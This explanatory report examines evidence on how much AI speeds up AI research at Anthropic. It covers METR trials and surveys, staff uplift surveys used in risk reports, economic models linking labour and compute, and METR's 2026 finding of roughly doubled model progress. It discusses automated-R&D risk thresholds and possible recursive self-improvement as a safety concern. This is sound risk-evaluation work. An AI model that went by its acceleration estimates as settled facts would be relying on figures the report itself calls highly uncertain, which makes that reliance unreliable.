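These results point to a modest speedup, but both intervals from the second trial include no effect. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. By then, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so those who expected the most from it tended not to take part. In addition, 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

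One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out a few of these tasks can hide nearly all of the benefit. Suppose a developer has one of them and nine other tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI. The ten tasks take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, an uplift of 1.9x. If the developer withholds the long task, METR sees only the other nine and finds no uplift.

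Other problems hid some of AI's benefit. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Abandoned tasks are probably longer than average, so leaving them out makes working without AI look faster than it is. Several developers found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while the agent was running. Some said the quality of their work also differed, for example in how many tests they wrote.

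METR therefore treats the results as a probable lower bound. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more. The bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out. But METR probably missed the most active AI users, and an AI developer's staff are more like those users than like the people who stayed in the trial.

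### What other technical workers reported

In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median reported gain from AI was 3x in speed and between 1.4x and 2x in the value of their work. The range for value comes from three questions. For example, METR asked workers how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

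One would expect this difference if people used AI partly for low-effort tasks of little value, and METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. People may also be unable to answer these questions accurately. METR designed two of the value questions to give roughly the same result, but the answers differed noticeably.

Respondents recalled a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The people and questions were different, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but respondents may have remembered the gain as larger than it was. On the same question, they put the gain at 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x a year later.

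METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect published work that two of them had made with AI, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and employers receive much of the benefit.

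METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. They know about the earlier trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. It may also have made them too cautious, since they work for the organisation that became known for finding a slowdown. But METR doesn't sell AI models, and its staff had no commercial reason to report a low figure and had access to the same tools as everyone else. Together with the transcript analysis, their answers suggest that a workplace can save a very large amount of time on some tasks while the value of its work as a whole increases fairly little.

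### The survey behind a risk report

Anthropic also asked the 16 people whose median estimate of their uplift from Opus 4.6 was 2x whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied mainly on their answers to argue that the danger of the model automating research was very low. It had little else to rely on because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule out that ability.

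Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who said it was likely or already possible, because some of their other answers were inconsistent with this. Several, for example, had given very low estimates of their own uplift or doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. The company reported that all five either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so it counted no one as believing the model could be a replacement.

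In its original review, METR disputed this count because one of the five had never directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also notes that the most pessimistic answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR also doubted that people could judge AI's effect on their work accurately, especially when they had to imagine what better tools would make possible.

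METR was less concerned about the small sample, the question's wording and the follow-up conversations. Anthropic had put the question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have prompted staff to agree. The company also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and employees may be less willing to stand by such an answer in a direct conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

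These criticisms are more about whether the model could replace a researcher than about the 2x estimate, but the doubts about sample size and self-assessment apply to both. Anthropic's incentives differed between the two, since a high uplift helps to sell coding agents, whereas a confident finding that the model could not replace a researcher spared the company from making a fuller safety case. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it made no redactions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use.

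Anthropic had already acknowledged part of the problem in the system card, where it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and explained why choosing the sample was hard. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. METR expected the company to correct the risk report's account of the missing answer. When Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. This time the company left the answers as they were, though it suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered them.

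Anthropic wrote in June that the true uplift in March was probably "somewhat lower" than the 4x figure. It noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact question, and that METR had found developers overestimating their gains. Anthropic still thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

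### Errors in both directions

Most errors in the surveys push the estimates up. People count tasks that AI makes quick as saving all the time they would have taken by hand, and those who like AI are more likely to answer. Respondents may also remember how quickly the first draft appeared but forget how long they spent correcting it. When an Anthropic employee had Mythos Preview write a technical tutorial, the model produced a long document with interactive figures. The employee found four factual errors in it, and the model did not catch them all when asked twice to check its facts.

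Staff can also overestimate a new model at first. In the first weeks that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, some staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff underrated.

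Errors that understate the uplift mostly affect the trials, which lacked the keenest users and the most suitable tasks. Measuring time on old tasks also leaves out the benefit of switching to better ones, such as running an experiment that was impractical before. In future trials, though, lost practice could exaggerate the uplift, because someone who hasn't written code by hand for months will probably be slower without AI than they were before they had it.

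The combined evidence makes a value uplift of 1.5x to 2x more plausible than 4x for Anthropic's researchers in March 2026. This range agrees with Redwood's guess and with the answers of METR's technical workers, but neither is a measurement of Anthropic's staff. The uplift has very likely grown since then because the models have improved, but an informal figure of 12x is weak evidence of how much.

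A developer that wants a better number has to decide which uplift it means and ask about that one. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers before the people who use the tools. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions, even if they aren't a representative sample. Managers may overlook time spent on corrections, while employees who follow AI forecasting closely may expect too much of the models, so it would make sense to ask both. Neutral wording, a larger sample and finer answer options would take very little effort. An outside organisation could also put the same questions to staff at several companies, which would make it harder for any company to choose a flattering version.

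Better survey questions can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, so a company also needs an experiment. METR suggests asking people what they would accept for giving up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. It has also considered short trials with higher pay or fixed tasks. An AI developer is unlikely to take agents away from its researchers for a month, but it could give each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Colleagues who didn't know which teams had the model could then rate the finished work. This would measure the uplift from the new model compared with the old one, not compared with having no AI. A few weeks would be long enough to judge engineering work but probably not most research.

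## Why faster staff do not mean equally faster research

Even if a developer knew its exact labour uplift, it could not calculate from that alone how much sooner its next model would be ready. Agents speed up some of a researcher's tasks more than others, and research also needs computing power to test ideas. Economists have simple formulas for how such inputs combine. The results depend on quantities that outsiders can only guess, but they can use the formulas to work out which guesses affect the results most.

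### When only the coding gets faster

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, describes how the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and coding becomes 8 times faster, those 20 hours shrink to 2.5 while the other 20 stay the same. The week's work then takes 22.5 hours, a speedup of 1.78x. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2x.

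The law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. If the researcher instead spends some of the saved time writing extra code, the gain in value is somewhat larger, as in METR's example of documents and code changes.

### From more code to faster researchers

Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as before. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this alone implies a labour uplift above 2x. This is a personal view, and others at METR disagree.

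Kwa divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, planning and writing up results, and combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people suggested. If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same and the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

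Amdahl's law gives 1.78x and Kwa gets 2.83x because the first calculation applies the factor of eight to the speed of writing each piece of code, while the second applies it to total code output. If researchers write each piece of code eight times faster but keep the same mix of tasks, their total code output rises only 1.78 times, and it can never more than double, however fast the coding becomes. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code, so they must have changed the mix. Kwa assumes they did so because the extra code was worth writing.

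The next question is how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero if each input is useless without a matching amount of the other, like left and right shoes. It is high if one can easily replace the other, like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas formula is the case in between, where σ = 1. For other values, Kwa uses a more general function, in which g is the speedup in coding, U is the uplift and M is the increase in code output:

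U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Amdahl's law is this formula with σ = 0. Kwa sets M at 8 and works out what else would have to be true at Anthropic for each value of σ.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
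| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so agents must have sped up coding enormously to raise output eightfold. If it is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup is enough. Kwa considers the first row implausible, because researchers at Anthropic surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

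This stability is partly luck, because the effect of the elasticity almost cancels out when code output grows by a factor of about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happened to be close to that. With the company's later figure of more than 45 times, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7x if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12.2x if it is 2, so the method no longer narrows the estimate much.

The result is also sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa holds it at 50% throughout but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. An eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 4.3x if β is 70% and 1.9x if it is 30%. The uplift exceeds 2x only if β is more than a third.

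### Whether the extra code is worth as much

Kwa first treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from before 2025, then relaxes this assumption in several ways.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding, such as making a quick chart, more than coding for a large training run. One version of the model assumes an 8x speedup on low-stakes code and a 2x speedup on high-stakes code. This lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33x and 2.66x, depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes before AI.

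Models may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is near the middle of that range, Anthropic's real output has grown 4.4 times. The uplift is then between 1.84x and 2.08x.

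Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, when models already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Newer models would have to be much wordier than their predecessors to explain that rise, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on anecdotes about the models, and people who no longer read the code have less reason to keep it short. Anthropic could settle the question fairly easily by measuring how many lines it can delete from old and new code without changing what the programs do.

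The hardest part to estimate is the value of code that works but barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a map of a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If people use their time sensibly, a job that takes one hour with AI and would take 25 by hand should be worth at least one hour of ordinary coding. But it may be worth only that hour, or 4% of the time it would take by hand. It could be worth even less, since Kwa concedes that people sometimes write code with agents because it is fun.

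Kwa's note includes a comment from a colleague, Nate Rush, who thinks these problems could be large enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's useful output has grown by a factor closer to 2.5 than 8. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6x. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible but objects to relying so heavily on one measure.

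Another problem is that merged code includes code for Anthropic's products. A new feature in Claude Code may be worth writing because it brings in customers, even if it does nothing for the next AI model. Engineers who work on such features don't fit the assumption in Kwa's model that people divide their time to get the most research done.

There is also reason to think the estimate is too low, since it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. Given the objections, a figure closer to 2x is more convincing for the second quarter of 2026, and it would fit with some growth since March.

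### Experiments need computing power

A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. A team might devise and code ten changes to a training method in a day, but have enough chips to test only three that week. Research therefore depends on experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, as well as on labour.

Ryan Greenblatt's model of how they combine appears in the Redwood Research article on Anthropic's 4x survey result:

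software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The pace of software progress is how quickly better algorithms and training methods let a developer get more from the same chips. In this model, the pace is proportional to (staff work)^0.55 × (chips)^0.45. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If staff work 4 times as fast but have no more chips, the pace rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

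Even that isn't the overall acceleration. Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power, and faster researchers don't change how quickly new chips arrive. Greenblatt guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from software and one third from larger training runs. A 4x labour uplift then makes overall progress about 1.75x as fast:

⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

To double overall progress, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of about 5.3x.

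The exponents are informed guesses. Greenblatt finds both 0.7 for labour with 0.3 for compute and the reverse somewhat plausible. The table shows the same calculation for all three pairs of exponents, with experiment compute and the growth of training runs unchanged.

| Exponents for labour and compute | Software progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
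|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |

With exponents that Greenblatt considers possible, a 4x uplift could more than double the pace of progress or raise it by only a third. The last column varies even more, because with a small exponent each further gain in speed adds less.

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave a much higher requirement, saying that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x. Redwood is very sceptical and notes that the figure would be about 8x under the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Greenblatt's formula, a 40x uplift would make overall progress more than 5 times as fast. For 40x to be right, the exponent for labour would have to be about 0.25, lower than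 in any row of the table. Anthropic did not publish its method, and it had an interest in a high number because its safety policy treated a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and it was arguing that it remained well below that threshold.

Kwa also uses Greenblatt's exponents but concludes that a labour uplift of about 3.5x would be enough to double the speed of software progress. This is lower than 5.3x because Kwa leaves out larger training runs. By the same measure, Kwa's 2.83x uplift would make software progress 1.77x as fast.

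Kwa warns against finding that reassuring, since companies are also adding chips. Compute is roughly tripling each year, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 (3^0.45). If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labour uplift reached 3.5x, AI R&D would be about 5.1 times as fast. Labour would contribute only a factor of two, so a threshold that counts only the effect of AI would capture little of the rest.

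### Working backwards from doubled progress

METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra worked backwards from this estimate to calculate how much faster the company's researchers would have to work to cause the speedup.

The first step separates software's contribution to progress from that of training compute. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total then takes four units a year. If larger training runs still supply one, software has to supply three, or 3 times its old pace. If software used to supply two thirds of the total, it needs 2.5 times its old pace. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

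The second step separates labour from experiment compute. Cotra gives them equal weight, so without extra chips, a company's software progress grows with the square root of labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast, it needs a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. Greenblatt's exponents give labour slightly more weight, which would lower the range to about 3.5x to 7.4x.

Finally, Cotra accounts for researchers finding the easiest improvements first. A faster team uses these up sooner, so it needs ever more labour to keep up its new pace. For example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one 40% harder. If hiring and new chips raise research effort by 40% a year, efficiency doubles once a year. AI then speeds up the researchers 4x, and efficiency starts to double twice a year. After one year, the next doubling is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times as hard as at the start, but hiring and new chips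 have supplied only 1.4 times the effort. AI has to make up the difference to keep efficiency doubling twice a year. With the square root in the formula, this takes a labour uplift of about 7.8x, nearly double the 4x at the start of the year.

This is why Cotra raises the estimate from 4–9x to about 10x, while calling it very uncertain. That is close to the staff's informal estimate of 12x, but the agreement only mildly supports either figure, because other equally reasonable assumptions would give anything from about 4x to well over 20x.

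Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute grows no faster than it used to. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. If labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, software progress rises by that factor too. Software could then improve 2 to 3 times as fast with a labour uplift of only 2x to 3x, before accounting for problems getting harder. Nobody can tell from the overall pace alone whether Anthropic's researchers became 9 times as productive, or became 3 times as productive and also got 3 times as much experiment compute.

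Diminishing returns would have a different effect if models did all the research, because better software would also mean more research labour. Suppose, in the example above, that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research work. With Greenblatt's exponent, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next improvement is only 1.4 times as hard, so progress would speed up slightly each time, even without new chips. With an exponent of 0.3, effort would grow only 1.23-fold and progress would slow.

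Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the first outcome is more likely. It estimates that software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, and concludes that the feedback would probably be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It also names a fixed supply of computing power as one of two major obstacles. Until models can do all of the research, people limit how much extra labour each improvement brings.

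### If labour can't replace chips

Extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips only up to a point, although Greenblatt's formula assumes that enough of it always will. Careful researchers can test an idea on a smaller model first, stop a failing run early, or find a bug before it wastes a week of computing. An agent can also free up chips by making the training code more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did at Google. But a team eventually runs out of ways to save computing and has to wait for its results.

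*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* uses the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily research compute and labour can replace each other. If the elasticity is above 1, each can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. The table varies the elasticity while keeping experiment compute fixed and using Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

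| Elasticity between labour and compute | Software progress with 4x labour | With 10x labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 2.1x | 3.5x | No limit |
| 2 | 2.4x | 4.8x | No limit |

The three lower rows are fairly close at 4x labour but differ more as the uplift grows. Today's data therefore can't easily show which row is right, although what happens later depends heavily on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour makes software progress only 2.2x as fast, so overall progress can't reach twice its old pace without more experiment compute.

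*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the assumption in the first row. It models progress in algorithms as depending on experiment compute alone, so faster staff make no difference. The paper argues that this assumption is plausible but adopts it mainly because it simplifies the link between compute and progress. It considers a version with human labour separately.

AI researchers also tend to see compute as the tighter limit. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. One said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute, so abundant AI labour would not bring enormous speedups. Researchers notice the hours they spend waiting for chips, though, and may find it harder to imagine how they would work with far more help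 planning experiments.

The history of the industry is some evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, yet the share of companies' spending that goes to chips has not steadily fallen. If neither input could replace the other, labour would have been the bottleneck, the extra chips should have become nearly useless long ago, and that share should have shrunk. If labour had become the bottleneck, a sudden supply of it from AI would produce a large jump in progress before compute began to limit progress again.

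Assuming an elasticity near 1 therefore seems reasonable for the uplifts of recent years, but not for a 100x uplift. Greenblatt similarly trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x.

### Where the work piles up

In the formulas, research is a blend of inputs, but staff usually notice a bottleneck when work piles up waiting for the next step. For example, a team might be able to write code for 10 experiments a week, review 15 and interpret 20. If agents make coding 4 times as fast, the team can write code for 40 experiments but still review only 15. Everyone who codes can truthfully report a 4x speedup, but the team finishes only 1.5 times as many experiments. The team can move people from coding to review, which helps until interpretation becomes the limit.

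Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who merges one change a day might spend half an hour reviewing a colleague's. If everyone on the team merged eight changes a day, each engineer would need to spend four hours a day reviewing at the same pace. They could review less carefully, let code wait, or leave more of the reviewing to Claude, which may miss the same errors as the copy of Claude that wrote the code.

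The strain also reaches companies outside AI. GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved sets of code changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, and its chief operating officer said it was "pushing incredibly hard" on capacity.

Anthropic's second bottleneck is deciding what to pursue. Its employees have used Claude to produce so many new ideas, tools and simulations that the company can't follow up on most of them. One employee said that people have the ideas, while models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. If that is right, more ideas are of little use to Anthropic unless somebody can tell which ones are good. The company considers this kind of judgement people's main advantage for now.

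Choosing the right experiments matters more when they are quick to write but limited chips restrict how many can run. Suppose a team has chips for 10 experiments a week and one idea in ten is worth pursuing. If agents help it write 100 experiments instead of 10, but it picks the 10 to run at random, it will make no more discoveries on average. If better judgement raises the number of good ideas among those 10 from one to two, the team will make discoveries twice as fast with the same chips.

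Anthropic thinks these limits may be temporary. It expects people to spend more of their time setting direction while Claude does the rest, and suggests that noticing and removing bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have. Anthropic has a motive to describe problems caused by growth, because a queue of unreviewed code makes its product look powerful. But it has little to gain from admitting that its staff can't review the code fast enough.

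METR's visit to Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the only outside check on these accounts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expected labour to replace scarce chips or expected Anthropic to get more of them. The difference matters a lot for a competitor that has equally good agents but can't afford the same increase in computing power.

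## Whether a developer's models now improve faster because of AI

Evaluators can use surveys and formulas to estimate how much AI should speed up a developer's research. They can also measure how fast the developer's models improve and compare this with an earlier period. The ratio of the two rates is the overall acceleration. If models gain in one year what used to take two, the acceleration is 2x, whatever the cause. It is harder to work out how much of the increase is due to AI, because a company that gives its staff coding agents is usually also hiring people and buying chips.

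### Anthropic's estimates before November 2026

In February 2026, Amodei put the total speedup from AI at 15% to 20%. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it argued that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its research. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic also wrote a private version of the August report, which METR later read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly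 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but many readers would have taken it to mean something like 1.5x. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had praised the company for volunteering alarming information, assuming that it was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic had left out how close to 2x it thought it was.

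Anthropic also had fewer tests to rely on by then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. This means the models scored so close to the maximum that the scores no longer showed which model was better.

Two system cards gave further estimates before METR finished its work. Mowshowitz reports that the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more, and the card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line put it at about 1.7x.

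Amodei's 15% to 20% and the August statement are about the speedup that AI causes, while METR's later figure of 2x is the overall acceleration from all causes. METR credits AI with about 80% of that acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1x to 2x, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8x. The fairest comparison is therefore between 1.15x or 1.2x in February and roughly 1.8x in October, which is still a very large change in eight months.

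### METR's assessment

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw the company's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of its speedup. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

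Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The team called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The finding covers only well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a fixed goal and a fixed test of success, such as making a program run faster without breaking it. A model could improve twice as fast at such tasks without improving any faster at deciding which research to fund. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), opens with the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR did not find that, and it says the link between its benchmark evidence and wider real-world ability is uncertain.

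METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to AI companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

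METR's result deserves somewhat more trust, though, because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula many of these calculations use, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### How AECI measures the pace

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Researchers need such an index because each benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models fail nearly all of its tasks, and later ones pass nearly all of them.

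An index of this kind estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A model one point above that difficulty should score 73%, and models two, three and four points above it should score 88%, 95% and 98%. Researchers can use the scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new, harder one to link the two benchmarks and place models from different years on one scale.

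The formula's ability estimates become less reliable as a benchmark saturates. The step from three points to four raises the score by only three percentage points, so a few badly graded tasks can change a strong model's estimated ability a lot. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR estimated the acceleration by comparing how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025. Its main analysis found an acceleration of 1.9x, as if, for example, the index had gone from rising 10 points a year to rising 19. This implies that Anthropic's models made as much progress in the last year as they would have made in roughly two years at the earlier rate. METR also published several other figures, which are easy to confuse.

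| METR's figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 2x | Overall judgement, which also draws on evidence the public can't see |
| 1.3x or 3x | Values of the overall judgement that would not have surprised METR |
| 1.9x | Main analysis of AECI |
| 1.5x to 2.8x | 95% confidence interval for the main analysis |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | Estimates from other ways of analysing AECI |
| 1.4x | Estimate when the analysis includes models from all developers |

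The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed.

Assumptions about task difficulty can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a new model raises the score on a benchmark from 80% to 90%. Its ability has grown a little if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the ones earlier models could do, and a lot if they are much harder. The score alone doesn't show which, so the researchers have to assume how much harder the tasks are. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The AECI evidence alone therefore can't rule out that the pace hardly changed.

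### A lasting change or a single jump

Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend, and some people suspected that this was a one-time gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis named for the size of the jump, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than the company's trend would predict. This fits leaked information about a new tier of models larger than the Opus line. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to trend.

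A one-time jump in the index and a lasting change in its pace can look the same for a year. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and a larger model adds 9 points once, the year's total is 19, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. In the second year, the index would rise by 10 points after a jump but by 19 after a lasting change.

Data from later models can help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in pace, and METR had data on models that Anthropic had not released. It dated each one by the day most employees could use it, so that it could be placed on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the data on unreleased models contradict this. METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.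 This is good evidence for a lasting change, though it covers only about a year, and outsiders can't check the compute data.

The earlier period is a weaker part of the comparison. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The 1.4x estimate, which includes all developers' models, gives some support to this possibility, since one of METR's two explanations for it is that AECI understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, so that AECI overstates the ability of its newest models. METR could not settle the matter with the figures it published.

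### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative.

Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was that this information could speed up other AI developers.

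Commercial sensitivity is a credible reason for some of the redactions. A competitor that learned which part of training had improved most would know where to put its own researchers. But the redactions also suit a company that wants to keep its lead, and they prevent anyone from checking how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially sensitive. He agreed with much of what METR had found, and he thinks AI does speed up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

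METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The public data are consistent with 1.1x and 1.4x as well as 2x, so anyone who accepts 2x is relying on METR's judgement of ambiguous evidence.

Midway through the exercise, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on it.

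### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

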